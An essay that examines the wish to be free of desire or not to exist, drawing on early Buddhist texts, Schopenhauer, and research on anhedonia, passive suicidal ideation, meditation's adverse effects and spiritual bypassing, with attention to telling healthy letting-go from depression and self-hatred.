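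The Buddha taught the surviving monks mindfulness of breathing, which he calls "a refreshing & pleasant abiding" and compares to a great rain cloud that settles the dust at the end of the hot season. In the first twelve of its sixteen steps, the meditator notices long and short breaths, calms the body, becomes sensitive to rapture and pleasure, and then gladdens, steadies and releases the mind. The meditator turns to impermanence, dispassion, cessation and relinquishment only in the last four. The goal was still dispassion and cessation, but the monks were to approach it with a mind that was already calm and glad.

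*The Mass Suicide of Monks in Discourse and Vinaya Literature* (Anālayo, 2014) compares eight versions of the story, two from discourses (one Pali, one Chinese) and six from the Vinayas, the monastic codes of different Buddhist schools. The codes use the story to introduce the rule against killing a human being or helping or inciting anyone to suicide. Horner (2014) translates the Pali code's version in *Vinaya Pitaka (1)*. In the codes and the Chinese discourse, a man kills monks who want to die. Several versions say that he felt remorse at first. In the Chinese discourse, a deity serving Māra, the tempter of Buddhist legend, then congratulates him on bringing monks to *nibbāna*, and he comes to believe that he is doing good. The storytellers clearly knew that people could mistake death for liberation, and they had the tempter's servant encourage the mistake.

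There are about sixty victims in all in three of the codes, up to sixty in a single day in the other three, and five hundred in a Pali commentary. In one code, the killer's first victim is a sick monk who wants to die, and the Buddha praises the meditation only afterwards. Anālayo thinks that monks dramatised the story as they taught it to new recruits. Only the two Pali versions include the Buddha's retreat, which looks like an attempt to explain how such a skilful teacher could have let the deaths happen. They became harder to explain once Buddhists believed that he knew everything. Pali commentators said that he had foreseen the deaths as the result of the monks' past deeds and could not prevent them.

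In every version, however, the Buddha recommends the practice only in general terms, and the monks take it up without detailed instructions. Anālayo presumes that full instructions would have kept them balanced. Elsewhere the Buddha compares contemplating the parts of the body to looking into a container full of grains, an image that does not evoke revulsion.

Anālayo concludes that historical events were only one influence on stories like this one. Other ascetics in ancient India accepted suicide in some circumstances and commonly regarded the body with disgust, so Buddhists had to teach new monks how Buddhist views differed. Richard Gombrich, in an addendum to the article, goes further and calls the story "totally absurd". He points out that neither Buddhists writing elsewhere nor their opponents mention such a spectacular event. He adds that Buddhists knew suicide would lead to another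 birth, probably in worse circumstances, and that in the story the Buddha makes a shocking misjudgement.

The opponents' silence is Gombrich's best argument, since they had every reason to raise the matter. His point about rebirth is weaker, because people overcome by disgust do not always act on the doctrines they know. The damage to the Buddha's reputation could even be evidence for the story, since it is not obvious why Buddhists would invent it and then preserve it in both their discourses and their codes. In any case, the story is poor evidence of how often meditation harms people, but much better evidence that early Buddhists thought an approved practice could turn into self-hatred and regarded this as a failure.

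### Disenchantment and disgust

The scholar Tse-fu Kuan, whom Anālayo quotes, says the monks did not realise that such practices are meant to remove "desire for the body, not the body itself". The intended result is disenchantment (*nibbidā*), which means losing fascination with experience by understanding it. The monks instead felt disgust, and the Pali uses the same three words for their feelings as for those of the people in *Held by Views* who delight in the idea of non-being.

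Ṭhānissaro quotes a passage that illustrates the alternative well. The Buddha asks his monks whether they would think that someone carrying off the grass and twigs in their grove was carrying *them* off. They would not, because the grass is not their self and does not belong to them. They also have nothing against the grass. He tells them to let go of the body, feelings and the rest of their experience in the same way, for their own long-term "welfare & happiness".

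To be ashamed of something, a person usually has to regard it as theirs. The monks at Vesālī were ashamed of their bodies, so they still regarded them as their own. If this is right, disgust leaves identification with the body in place, whereas disenchantment loosens it, so disgust is not an advanced stage of disenchantment that people reach by practising too hard.

The early texts do not fit this distinction neatly. Several of the Vinayas compare the monks' disgust to that of a young person, fond of ornaments, who finds a carcass hanging around their neck. In another discourse Sāriputta, who is fully liberated, uses the same comparison to say that his own body disgusts him. Anālayo finds this out of place, because Sāriputta has just likened his mind to earth, water, fire and wind, which do not react when people throw dirt on them. He suggests that the comparison may have come from elsewhere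 during oral transmission, but admits that this is speculative, since two Chinese parallels contain similar statements. In another Pali discourse a nun says that her "foul body" repels her, but neither of the discourse's parallels includes the remark. Early Buddhists seem to have been ambivalent about how much of the ascetic attitude to keep. Harsh words about the body therefore do not prove self-hatred, but not everyone who uses them necessarily has Sāriputta's composure.

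### Schopenhauer on suicide

The German philosopher Arthur Schopenhauer reached a similar conclusion from different premises in section 69 of the first volume of *The World as Will and Representation* (1818), written before he knew much about Buddhism. He held that a single blind striving, which he called the will, underlies everything and appears in living things as the will to live. Because this striving never finds lasting satisfaction, he argued, life consists largely of suffering. The only real escape, in his view, is to deny the will, as he believed saints and ascetics did.

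Despite his pessimism, Schopenhauer does not recommend suicide, because he thinks it affirms the will. People who have denied the will turn away from life's pleasures, whereas a suicidal person still wants life and objects only to the conditions under which they have it. He also argues that suicide achieves nothing, since it destroys one individual and leaves the will untouched. He compares the person to a patient who stops a painful operation that would have cured them. In his account, a suicidal person remains attached to what they are trying to escape, like the dog circling its post. This fits many people in crisis, who want a particular pain to stop and want to live once it does.

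Schopenhauer's claim fits some severely depressed people less well, because they are not holding out for better conditions. If they were given the job, partner or health they lack, they might feel nothing, because they currently cannot want or enjoy such things. Schopenhauer could answer that depression is one of the conditions they object to, and that they would want to live if it lifted. That is often true, and it is an excellent reason to treat depression. But if "conditions" can include a person's whole state of mind, it is hard to see what could count against his claim. The ascetic could equally be said to object only to the conditions of life, since the ascetic would presumably not object to an existence without suffering.

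The Buddhist account avoids this difficulty because it treats craving for non-existence as a distinct kind of craving, which a person can have without secretly hoping for something better.

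## Depression, self-punishment and numbness as sources of the wish

Psychologists have adapted the Buddhist ideal of letting go into a measurable concept called non-attachment. Tremblay, Van Gordon and Elander (2024) review its definitions in *Toward Greater Clarity in Defining and Understanding Nonattachment*. On one influential definition, a non-attached person is not stuck on ideas or objects and feels no "internal pressure to acquire, hold, avoid, or change" things. Because this includes pressure to avoid, someone desperate to get rid of an experience is as attached as someone desperate to keep it. Non-attached people also continue to care about others. Tremblay and colleagues point out that Buddhism requires active compassion, so letting go should not lead to withdrawal.

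A wish to be free of desire can come from states of mind that have little in common with such freedom. Some people have lost their desires because of depression, while others feel they do not deserve what they want. For still others, self-awareness has become so painful that they want it to stop.

### When desire has already gone

Anhedonia is a loss of interest or pleasure in things a person used to enjoy. *The neurobiology of motivational anhedonia in patients with depression* explains that it is one of the two main criteria for a depressive episode in the DSM-5, the American manual of psychiatric diagnosis. A person can lose interest or pleasure without losing both. For example, they may have no desire for a meal but still enjoy it once they start eating.

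*Blunted anticipation, but not consummation, of food rewards in depression* describes an experiment in which participants rated how much they wanted and liked food, both in advance and when they received it. Those with more severe anhedonia wanted the food less in advance, but their wanting increased more once they had it. Their advance ratings of liking were lower by almost as much, but this reduction was not statistically significant. The experiment is therefore better evidence that wanting is reduced in anhedonia than that liking is preserved.

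If depression often impairs wanting, then helping the depressed man from the earlier example to want less could lead him to miss evenings with friends that he would still have enjoyed.

Losing desire in this way usually hurts. Edwards, Osei-Cobbina and colleagues (2026), in *Illuminating a joyless life*, interviewed 17 adults in Britain who had depression or psychosis and had lost pleasure in things. The participants described themselves as disconnected, numb or empty more often than sad. A man who loved football said he would watch a match with "a blank stare". Another cried most evenings over what she had missed. Some blamed themselves, including one who asked, "What's wrong with me that I'm not enjoying it?"

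The researchers recruited participants through mental health organisations and clinics, and people untroubled by a loss of pleasure had less reason to come forward. Even so, the interviews show that a person can lack desire and still be far from peace. People with anhedonia may eat without passion for the taste, as the Buddha reportedly did, but many grieve for the enjoyment they have lost.

The interviews suggest why someone who already wants so little might ask to want less. Participants dreaded events they felt they should enjoy, and sensed that their friends expected this too. Giving up on enjoyment would remove that pressure. Some participants had found a better way to reduce it, by going out for another reason, such as seeing friends or feeling that they had accomplished something. This is fairly close to non-attachment, since they stopped requiring themselves to have a good time without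 giving up their friends.

Almost all of them said they had never talked about anhedonia before or had not known it had a name. Someone who lacks the clinical word could easily pick up a Buddhist one instead and come to think of numbness as an achievement.

### Feeling undeserving

People who punish themselves may have many desires but feel guilty about them. Tremblay and colleagues quote a description of non-attached people as engaged with the present without "self-aggrandizement or self-degradation". The person in the earlier example who is ashamed of wanting a better room degrades themselves by giving it up, and thinks they deserve the degradation.

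A technique from acceptance and commitment therapy, which Tremblay and colleagues compare with non-attachment, shows what letting go might involve here. A client who thinks "I am a bad person" learns to notice this as a thought, and can then decide whether to act on it. Someone who gives up the room out of shame has already acted on the thought, and has probably made it more convincing. They need to let go of the judgement, which a programme for weakening desire would leave unchanged.

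Little research directly examines people who want to be free of desire because they feel undeserving. The closest evidence comes from studies of suicidal thinking. *Negative self-appraisal* examines the reasons suicidal people gave for wanting to die, which included harsh self-judgement, loneliness, hopelessness and a desire to escape. *Examining contemporaneous and temporal associations of real-time suicidal ideation using network analysis* describes a study that tracked people's thoughts and feelings as they occurred. When participants wished to be dead, they also tended to feel that they were a burden to others.

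The evidence on feeling like a burden is mixed, because the reasons people gave in *Negative self-appraisal* did not support a well-known theory that this feeling is central to suicide. Both findings could be right, since a feeling can accompany a thought without being the reason a person gives for it. Neither finding shows how many people who deny themselves things become suicidal, and most presumably do not. But the belief that one's wants take up space that belongs to others is close enough to feeling like a burden to deserve attention when someone expresses it.

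### Escaping from oneself

In 1990 the psychologist Roy Baumeister proposed that suicide can be the last step in an attempt to escape from oneself. He did not mean that people start out wanting to die. They want to stop being aware of themselves, and they reach that point by stages. *First- and Second-Generation Psychological Theories of Suicidal Behaviour* and later articles describe the theory roughly as follows:

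1. A person falls short of a standard, either their own or someone else's. The standard may have been unrealistic, or something bad may have happened to them.
2. They blame themselves for it and overlook their circumstances.
3. They become intensely aware of themselves as inadequate, unloved or guilty.
4. This awareness makes them anxious and depressed.
5. To get away from these feelings, they narrow their attention to the present moment and to immediate sensations, where they do not have to think about what kind of person they are. Baumeister called this cognitive deconstruction.
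6. The narrowing also weakens their inhibitions, which makes impulsive acts more likely, including a suicide attempt.

*Dysregulation in level of goal and action identification across psychological disorders* notes that researchers have used the same theory to explain binge eating and heavy drinking. Most people who try to escape from themselves evidently find another way.

The third stage resembles the self-disgust of the people who overreach in *Held by Views*. In both accounts, people suffer from who they think they are and come to see the end of that self as a relief. Baumeister's theory also explains why such people might be drawn to Buddhism, since a teaching that there is no fixed self can sound like a promise that the person they are ashamed of will go away.

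Baumeister's fifth stage looks a little like mindfulness, since a meditator also attends to present sensations such as the breath. But a person practising mindfulness lets painful thoughts come and watches them pass, while a person in the fifth stage tries to keep them out. There is no evidence here that ordinary meditation weakens inhibitions. However, somebody could follow the breath to avoid thinking about themselves, which would be spiritual bypassing.

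Evidence for Baumeister's theory is limited. *Negative self-appraisal* compared five theories of suicide with the reasons people gave for wanting to die. Baumeister's fitted best and was the only one that covered the desire to escape, but it underemphasized loneliness and relationships, and none of the five covered every reason. Because the study compared the theories only with people's stated reasons, it did not test whether Baumeister's stages happen in order.

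*Relationship between self-esteem and suicidal ideation before and during COVID-19* tests part of the sequence in people who were not psychiatric patients. The researchers used distress to represent the fourth stage and hopelessness to represent the fifth, and examined whether the two might connect low self-esteem with suicidal thoughts. Hopelessness seems a poor substitute for cognitive deconstruction, because it is a belief about the future, while in the theory the person's attention has narrowed to the present. The researchers defend the choice by citing earlier work in which hopeless people also focused on the present, but this evidence is indirect.

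Other research supports the general idea of escape without the six stages. *Functional Coping Dynamics and Experiential Avoidance in a Community Sample* cites evidence that distress itself matters less to suicidal behaviour than the judgement that an experience is unbearable and must be extinguished. *On mental pain and suicide risk in modern psychiatry* describes a wish for consciousness to stop because it has become so painful, and adds that people do not go on to suicide when the pain lessens. That last claim is too simple to hold in every case, but it is hopeful.

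The experienced meditator would probably still have her wish if her mood improved, because she was fairly content when she made the request. This contrast is only a rough guide, however, since plenty of sincere people turn to Buddhism when life is going badly and lose interest when it improves.

### How common it is to wish not to exist

Passive suicidal ideation is the wish not to exist without any intention to act on it, while active suicidal ideation involves thinking about ending one's own life. The passive form can sound fairly mild. *Prevalence of suicidal ideation among married and cohabiting women in Sri Lanka* counts thoughts of wanting to "not be awake" as passive ideation, though it also notes that researchers have no agreed definition of suicidal ideation in general. Wanting not to be awake is close to the depressed man's feeling that wanting nothing would be restful.

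*Late-Life Suicidal Ideation in Nordic and Central-European Countries* covers 11,712 people aged 50 and over in seven countries. About 3% of the men and 5.3% of the women reported passive suicidal thoughts. Among men, the rate was 1.2% for those who were not lonely and 15.7% for those who felt very lonely. A quarter of very lonely women had such thoughts.

Bryan Levman doubted that many people crave non-existence. Judging by these figures, he was right about most people, even in old age. Only 4.4% of men aged 81 to 94 reported passive suicidal thoughts, although this was nearly twice the rate among men aged 50 to 64. But a few per cent of the population is still a lot of people, so an assistant with millions of users should expect to hear from some of them. Those who write to it late at night may well be lonelier than average, though that is a guess.

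It is harder to say how much danger the thought indicates. Rodríguez Barrera, Cabello Salmerón and colleagues (2025) surveyed 775 trainee health workers in Spain for *Prevalence and risk factors of passive suicidal ideation among healthcare professional*. They argue that passive ideation has received too little attention as a warning sign because the person has no plan. Neither their survey nor the survey of older people followed participants to see who later attempted suicide, so neither can show how likely someone with the thought is to do so. Some related evidence does point to risk. *Anhedonia*, a review of treatments, links anhedonia to a higher risk of suicide, and in the real-time study hopelessness predicted later passive thoughts. The lack of a plan is only partly reassuring, and a clinical risk assessment is needed to find out more.

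In the real-time study, people also felt less calm when they had passive suicidal thoughts. This fits Anālayo's view that a serene wish to dissolve into something greater differs from a suicidal person's despair. But the finding is an average, and some people with suicidal thoughts will seem calm.

### The Nonattachment Scale

If non-attachment were just numbness, people who had more of it should be more depressed. In 2010 the psychologists Sahdra, Shaver and Brown published the Nonattachment Scale, a questionnaire that can be used to test this. They drew on Buddhist writings and consulted Buddhist teachers and scholars to develop it. The scale has 30 statements, which people rate from 1 (disagree strongly) to 6 (agree strongly).

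Tremblay and colleagues cite studies in which higher scores went with less depression, anxiety and suicidal thinking, and others in which they went with more kindness and empathy. Sahdra and her colleagues found that high scorers were less likely to feel cut off from their thoughts and feelings and had less trouble identifying their emotions, which is the opposite of what one would expect if they were numb.

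Later researchers have produced shorter versions. *Living well by letting go* describes a seven-statement scale that showed nearly the same pattern of correlations as the original when tested on 504 Americans and Australians. In *Letting Go of Self*, Whitehead, Bates and colleagues (2018) developed another seven-statement scale, for non-attachment to ideas about oneself. They selected the statements using answers from 445 people and checked the result in samples of 388 and 338. Higher scores correlated with greater well-being.

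Whitehead and colleagues' scale measures "non-attachment to self", which they define as the ability to deal flexibly with thoughts and feelings about oneself without fixating on them or trying to control them. The term sounds much like a wish to be rid of oneself, but someone who wants to stop being who they are is fixated on thoughts about themselves, so they should score low if they answer accurately.

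On average, healthy non-attachment and depression differ measurably. But we can't conclude from the correlations that letting go protects people from depression. Depression might make it harder to let go, or something else, such as a secure childhood, might make letting go easier and depression less likely. Tremblay and colleagues report the direction of the correlations but not their size, so we can't tell from their review how many depressed people score high on non-attachment.

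Another problem is that the scale's negative correlation with depression comes partly from how the scale is defined. *Group Mindfulness-Integrated Cognitive Behavior Therapy (MiCBT) Reduces Depression and Anxiety* describes it as measuring how even-tempered, flexible and receptive a person is, and depressed people will tend to score low on these qualities whatever they think about possessions or desire. The definition still fits the Buddhist view that a liberated person is balanced and receptive, but the correlation is weaker evidence than it looks.

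An AI assistant also could not simply give people the questionnaire and offer its programme to those who score well. A numb person might agree that they do not cling to things, but only because they have stopped caring about them. Such misunderstandings matter less across hundreds of people, so the scale works as a research tool, but they could matter a great deal for one person.

Experiments have not yet isolated the effect of non-attachment. In a randomised trial, the therapy in *Group Mindfulness-Integrated Cognitive Behavior Therapy* reduced depression and anxiety compared with patients' usual treatment, and the researchers used the Nonattachment Scale as one of their measures. But the therapy combined mindfulness with cognitive behaviour therapy, so the trial cannot show that becoming less attached was what helped. Tremblay and colleagues found no research on treatments designed specifically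 to increase non-attachment, so we don't know how teaching only non-attachment would affect depressed people.

### Lost motivation and numbness among meditators

Meditation is the main way Buddhists try to weaken craving, but it does not always leave people better off. In *The varieties of contemplative experience*, Lindahl, Fisher and colleagues (2017) analysed interviews with 60 Western Buddhists about difficulties related to meditation. The Theravāda, Zen and Tibetan traditions were each represented by 20 people. Most of the 60 taught meditation, and 43% had practised for more than 10,000 hours. For nearly three-quarters, the difficulties began during or just after a retreat.

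Some of these difficulties affected desire directly:

- 78% reported that their motivations or goals had changed.
- 18% had lost the desire for things they used to enjoy, or the motivation to pursue goals.
- 17% felt less emotion or had become detached from their emotions, and a few people said they had no emotions at all.
- 18% reported suicidality, sometimes after becoming severely depressed.

The researchers looked for people who had run into trouble. They asked teachers to tell students with notable or challenging experiences about the study, and excluded four volunteers who had not had any, as well as people whose symptoms had another obvious cause. As *Doing no harm in mindfulness-based programs* points out, the interviews therefore don't show how often meditators in general have such difficulties. Nor do they show that meditation makes 18% of people suicidal.

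The interviews show that committed Buddhists with years of practice can lose desire in a harmful way. They also suggest that this loss is different from the change of direction many people hope for when they take up meditation. More than four times as many participants reported changed motivations or goals as reported lost desire or motivation, and participants described only the loss as impairing.

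Participants and the people around them often disagreed about what was happening. Lindahl and colleagues found little consensus about which experiences were goals of practice and which were side effects. A quarter of the participants had lost even a basic sense of self, and some felt that they no longer existed. They might hear that this was progress or that they were ill, depending on whom they asked, and conflicting explanations often confused participants. Shame about their experiences added a good deal to their distress.

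Surveys give a better idea of how common these problems are. For *Prevalence of meditation-related adverse effects in a population-based sample* (2021), Goldberg, Lam and colleagues used an online research platform to recruit Americans matched to the national population by age, gender and race. They then questioned 434 people who had tried meditation at least once, so the survey could include people who had given it up. Only 7% had been on a retreat lasting several days.

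Among respondents, 16% said meditation had made it hard to enjoy things, 18% said it had made them feel distant or cut off from other people, and 20% said it had made them feel disconnected from everything. These effects were usually brief, but about 3.5% had trouble enjoying things for a month or longer, and the same share felt disconnected for that long. Meditation had impaired the functioning of 10.6% to some degree. Even so, 89% were glad they had meditated, and the figure was almost as high among those who reported problems. The questionnaire had no specific question about suicidal thoughts, so it cannot be compared with the interviews on that point.

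Other surveys give different figures, partly because they ask different people different questions. *Incidence and Predictors of Meditation-Related Unusual Experiences and Adverse Effects* reports that 31.4% of 886 American meditators had a challenging or distressing experience, and 9.1% had some impairment. When the researchers used a checklist of problems, 78.3% reported at least one. *Development and Validation of the Inventory of Meditation Experiences (IME)* (2024) explains that this figure includes anything a participant rated as "slight" or stronger. The researchers also used quotas to balance beginners with more experienced meditators, who would otherwise have made up less of the sample.

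*Prevalence, predictors and types of unpleasant and adverse effects of meditation* (Pauly, Bergmann and colleagues, 2021) found that 22% of 1,370 regular meditators reported a particularly unpleasant experience. For 13% it was at least moderately distressing. Those who had had a mental disorder before they started meditating had 1.6 times the odds of such an experience. The researchers recruited through meditation centres, teachers and social media, and fewer than one in six of those who began the survey finished it. People with something to report may have been more likely to finish.

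All these surveys rely on participants to judge whether meditation caused their problems, and depressed people may blame meditation for feelings they would have had anyway. In *Prevalence and Predictors of Self-Reported Adverse Experiences in Digital Meditation Training*, Beloborodova, Smith and colleagues (2026) studied distressed people using a meditation app. Adverse experiences were reported by 27.9% of the students in one trial and 10.1% of the adults in another, and were more common among people who were more depressed at the start. In the second trial, participants who listened to the app's lessons but did none of its guided meditations reported problems "as a result of meditation" about as often as those who had meditated.

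This is good reason to suspect that meditation did not cause some of the distress attributed to it in surveys, but it does not show that meditation is harmless. Participants had chosen whether to meditate, and only 40 people in that trial reported an adverse experience, so the researchers could easily have missed a real difference. A short daily session on an app is also very different from a silent retreat. Pauly and colleagues found that people who had been on a retreat had almost twice the odds of a particularly unpleasant experience, although they may differ from other meditators in other ways too.

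If the experienced meditator came home from a retreat less interested in her colleagues' salaries, she would have got what she asked for, but it would be a mistake to count a loss of interest in her friends as further progress.

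## Spiritual bypassing

People can more easily mistake a loss of feeling for progress when the feeling was painful. In the early 1980s John Welwood, an American psychotherapist who practised Buddhism, noticed that some members of spiritual communities, including people whose practice he respected, seemed to use meditation to get around their emotional "unfinished business". He called this spiritual bypassing. *The Spiritual Bypass Scale-Brazilian Adaptation* (Picciotto, Fox and colleagues, 2018) quotes his original definition, a tendency to "avoid or prematurely transcend basic human needs, feelings, and developmental tasks". Welwood added that he felt tempted to do the same.

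### Detachment from need and grief

In Tricycle's interview *Human Nature, Buddha Nature*, Welwood describes someone who tries to practise non-attachment by dismissing their need for love. He says this only drives the need "underground", and the person may then act on it unconsciously and do harm. Someone who claims to need nobody might, for instance, turn cold whenever their partner has other plans. In Science and Nonduality's *On Spiritual Bypassing and Relationship*, which reproduces part of the same interview, Welwood says that bypassing often does its worst damage in relationships.

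People can treat grief in the same way, as the bereft woman does when she calls missing her partner "just craving". A Buddhist might well agree that craving is part of it, so the description works well as a defence, letting her say something true about her grief without having to feel it.

Welwood (2010), in *Embodying Your Realization*, also worried about shame. He thought that many Asian teachers, however warm, did not understand how common self-hatred and guilt were among their Western students, and were even less likely to notice bypassing. The story of the monks at Vesālī shows that early Buddhists knew about self-disgust, though Welwood may be right about some teachers.

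Welwood did not want therapy to replace Buddhism. He had found Western psychology too narrow, and went through a period of aversion to it as he became more involved in Buddhism. In an essay for Tricycle, he says that spiritual work deals with what is universal and unconditioned, while psychological work deals with a person's own conditioned ways of experiencing things. On this view, someone can make progress in one for years and almost none in the other.

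The difficult word in his definition is "prematurely". Buddhists hope to go beyond grief, so a critic cannot call every attempt to do so avoidance. There has to be some difference between letting go of a feeling too early and letting go at the right time.

Jack Engler, an American psychologist and meditation teacher, wrote in the 1980s, "You have to be somebody before you can be nobody." In insight meditation, people watch their thoughts and feelings so closely that their seemingly solid, continuous self comes to look like a stream of passing events. Engler argued that this is safe only for people who already have a fairly stable sense of self, and that those whose sense of self is fragmented may become more fragmented. He also suspected that such people were often drawn to Buddhism because the teaching that there is no fixed self seemed to explain their inner emptiness and even dignify it.

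The slogan is awkward for a Buddhist, because if there is no permanent self, it is hard to see why anyone should have to build one first. In a 2003 essay, Engler gave up the view that psychological growth and insight must come one after the other. He distinguished the ordinary psychological capacities that people need, such as coping with strong feelings, from the belief in a separate, permanent self, which they can do without.

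The revised view is more plausible, since few people could be sure they had finished becoming somebody. But on this view, "prematurely" can no longer mean "before completing a stage of development". A more modest test would be whether someone has put a feeling aside before finding out what it is. By that test, the woman whose partner left has let go too early, however developed her sense of self is.

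### The Spiritual Bypass Scale

For about three decades the evidence for bypassing came mainly from therapists' observations. Fox, Cashwell and Picciotto (2017), in *The Opiate of the Masses*, then developed a questionnaire, the Spiritual Bypass Scale-13, using answers from 661 Americans. They tried 22 statements on 348 people, dropped nine, and checked the remaining 13 on another 313. Respondents rate how true each statement is of them on a four-point scale. The statements form two subscales:

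- Psychological Avoidance has nine statements about using spirituality to sidestep difficult emotions and experiences. In one of them, the respondent says that seeking spiritual guidance is more important to them than seeking psychological help.
- Spiritualizing has four statements about exaggerating the spiritual significance of ordinary events. One attributes the hardships of people the respondent knows to "spiritual attack/oppression".

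Answers within the scale were reasonably consistent, with reliability coefficients between 0.75 and 0.87, where 1 would be perfect. The links with distress were modest. According to Picciotto and colleagues' summary of the American study, people who scored higher on Psychological Avoidance tended to be less depressed, while those who scored higher on Spiritualizing tended to be more stressed and anxious.

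Picciotto and colleagues found much the same when they gave the scale to 729 Brazilians. Spiritualizing correlated at only 0.10 with both depression and anxiety. Psychological Avoidance had almost no correlation with either, but the two subscales overlap considerably, which can hide a relationship. When the researchers compared people with similar Spiritualizing scores, those who scored higher on Psychological Avoidance reported less depression and anxiety. Together the subscales accounted for about 3% of the variation in depression and 2% of the variation in anxiety, so a therapist could learn very little about someone's mood from their scores.

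It is also unclear what the negative link means. Turning to spirituality may protect people from depression, at least for a while. Or, as Picciotto and colleagues suggest, people who are good at avoiding their distress may not report it. These explanations are hard to tell apart with a self-report questionnaire. The bereft woman could score high on avoidance and sincerely say she feels fine.

One of the original statements measures this fairly directly. Respondents say whether their spiritual life helps them feel their emotions more fully, and agreement counts against bypassing. Answers to it did not fit with the other answers in either of two Brazilian samples, so the researchers removed the statement. They think Brazilians understood it as describing an unrealistically positive way of handling emotions.

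Toussaint, Fox and colleagues (2021), in *Initial Psychometric Properties of the Spiritual Bypass Scale*, tested the scale on 250 students in India, and the answers again formed two subscales. But as Patel and Kumar (2026), in *Spiritual bypassing among Indian women*, point out, this shows only that the statements go together, and they could go together without capturing what bypassing consists of in India. (They also cite a study in which higher scores on the scale predicted symptoms of depression and anxiety, so the research does not all suggest that avoidance is harmless.)

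In *Cross-Cultural Analysis of Spiritual Bypass*, Motiño, Saiz and colleagues (2021) gave a 12-statement Spanish version of a spiritual bypass questionnaire to 262 Hondurans and 173 Spaniards. On a scale from 0 to 36, the Hondurans averaged 22.4 and the Spaniards 9.6, although the two groups were of similar age and reported similar numbers of recent losses and similar support from people close to them. The Hondurans also reported slightly more peace and meaning in their lives, which would be surprising if a high score meant that someone was coping badly. Among the Hondurans, higher scores went with fewer losses and more support, the opposite of what the researchers had expected.

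Motiño and colleagues did not measure depression or anxiety, and they recruited through social networks, so we can't conclude that high scorers are healthy. But there is a simpler explanation for the gap. Ninety per cent of the Hondurans prayed, compared with 29% of the Spaniards, and one of the statements is that the respondent's first wish when in emotional pain is to pray or meditate about it. A devout person could agree with that and still feel the pain while praying.

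### Bypassing and ordinary religious coping

These results support the complaint that the concept of spiritual bypassing treats the ordinary ways religious people get through hard times as an illness. Patel and Kumar (2026) take this complaint seriously in *It helps me cope*, a meta-ethnography that reinterprets five interview studies together, with a reported total of 55 participants. The participants included Muslim Americans, African American women in Pentecostal churches, and African Americans recovering from opioid addiction.

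The participants turned to religion because they were in more pain than they could manage and it was the help they knew, not because they had set out to avoid their feelings. One man, who lost his job and his fiancée in the same week, said of his return to religion that he "simply had no choice". A woman who could not tell her family about her trouble called Islam her anchor that year. Patel and Kumar compare bypassing at this stage to scaffolding, which supports a person in an emergency but is not meant to be permanent. Problems come later if the person keeps praying or meditating but never grieves.

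Participants often recognised their spiritual bypassing only when something disrupted it. For some it was a breakdown, and for others a close relationship that stirred up feelings their practice had suppressed, much as Welwood would have predicted. Someone they trusted, such as a friend or a therapist who understood their religion, helped by not making them choose between their faith and their mental health. They kept their religion but no longer used it to avoid their emotions.

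This account is encouraging but somewhat too neat. All the participants were looking back on bypassing they had at least partly left behind, so the studies could not include people who never stopped. Patel and Kumar acknowledge that the lead researcher's field, transpersonal psychology, tends to treat suffering as a step towards spiritual growth and may have influenced their interpretation. Four of the five studies were unpublished dissertations, and none focused on Buddhists.

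One of the five studies hardly fits the account. In it, other people, mostly pastors and church elders, imposed bypassing on the 14 participants. Some participants described leaders who quoted the Bible to dismiss suicidal thoughts. Patel and Kumar accept that this was coercion and should not be called adaptive. So whether bypassing is a form of coping depends partly on whether people do it themselves or others impose it on them.

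Patel and Kumar make nearly the opposite criticism, that the usual concept leaves out some people who need help. Welwood had in mind people who chose a spiritual path and then used it to avoid something. Patel and Kumar's paper is about urban, middle-class Indian Hindu women who grew up with the ideal of the devoted, uncomplaining wife, and many of them never made such a choice. A woman may learn as a girl that her hardships are her karma, that forbearance is a virtue, and that selfless service is the highest aspiration. If she is angry at being mistreated, or grieves over her position, she may conclude that she isn't detached enough.

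Patel and Kumar blame particular uses of these teachings, not Hinduism itself. They mention the poet Mirabai, whose devotion to Krishna was a way of refusing what her family expected of a wife. They present no new data and describe their claims as hypotheses, but they cite a survey of 304 Indian women. In that survey, women from families that demanded conformity were more likely to silence themselves, and women who silenced themselves were more likely to be depressed.

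Their most useful distinction here is between desire that someone has renounced and desire that never formed. They describe a clinician's depressed patients who spoke of their selflessness as a kind of blankness. These patients had no wants to give up, because nobody had ever treated them as people who could have preferences. Engler's original point can therefore be restated without his stages, as the claim that a person can only renounce a desire they have had.

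To tell renunciation from emptiness, Patel and Kumar suggest asking, "If nothing were expected of you for a day, what would you want?" Someone who has renounced things can usually answer, and may even enjoy the question. The researchers admit that the distinction is hard to apply, since a clinician can mistake real renunciation for emptiness as easily as the reverse. Depression can also leave a person unable to answer, even if they wanted many things a year earlier.

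Some of their reasoning should make a reader uneasy. They imagine a woman who reports no conflict about effacing herself, feels wholly supported by God, and shows no problems on any existing questionnaire. They regard her lack of conflict as clinically meaningful. A sceptic could object that their theory can't be proved wrong if distress indicates a problem and contentment is taken to indicate a hidden one. They answer that the assessment also checks for signs that she is well, such as whether she has ever changed or skipped a practice, can call something unjust while accepting it, and can name something she wants. They also imagine an experienced contemplative who deliberately holds back her anger. She appears unwell on the standard measures but well on theirs, because she can still feel the anger and has used her practice to help change her circumstances.

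The complaint that the concept pathologises religious coping is therefore largely right about the scale. A high score may mean little more than that someone is religious, and it would be a mistake to treat half of Honduras as emotionally avoidant. The complaint is less convincing against Welwood's idea, which concerns what a practice does for a person. One widow prays and can then bear to think about her husband. Another prays whenever she starts to think about him, so that she won't have to, though even this may be sensible in the first month after his death. A questionnaire would probably score them alike, but most religious people would see the difference and would not feel insulted if someone pointed it out.

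### Bypassing and craving for non-existence

Spiritual bypassing is aversion with a spiritual justification. It and the craving for non-existence can occur separately. Someone who is bypassing wants particular feelings to go away and expects to be there afterwards to enjoy their absence, whereas someone who craves non-existence wants the one who has the feelings to stop existing.

The woman whose partner left is bypassing, but nothing suggests that she craves non-existence. Suppose she is also planning a summer holiday with her sister and hopes to meet someone new once she is "past all this". She objects to her grief because it is getting in the way of her life. She may need more time to mourn, and perhaps a friend who lets her talk about him.

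Suppose a retired bus driver with severe arthritis has no religion and has never meditated. He tells his doctor and his daughter how much it hurts and how afraid he is of getting worse. On some evenings he wishes that he did not exist, which is very close to the Sarvāstivāda description of craving for non-existence. He is not bypassing anything, because he uses no spiritual idea and knows what he feels, although his wish could be called the most complete avoidance possible. Advising him to face his emotions would be useless, since he already faces them. He needs better treatment for his pain, and someone who asks about the wish and takes it seriously.

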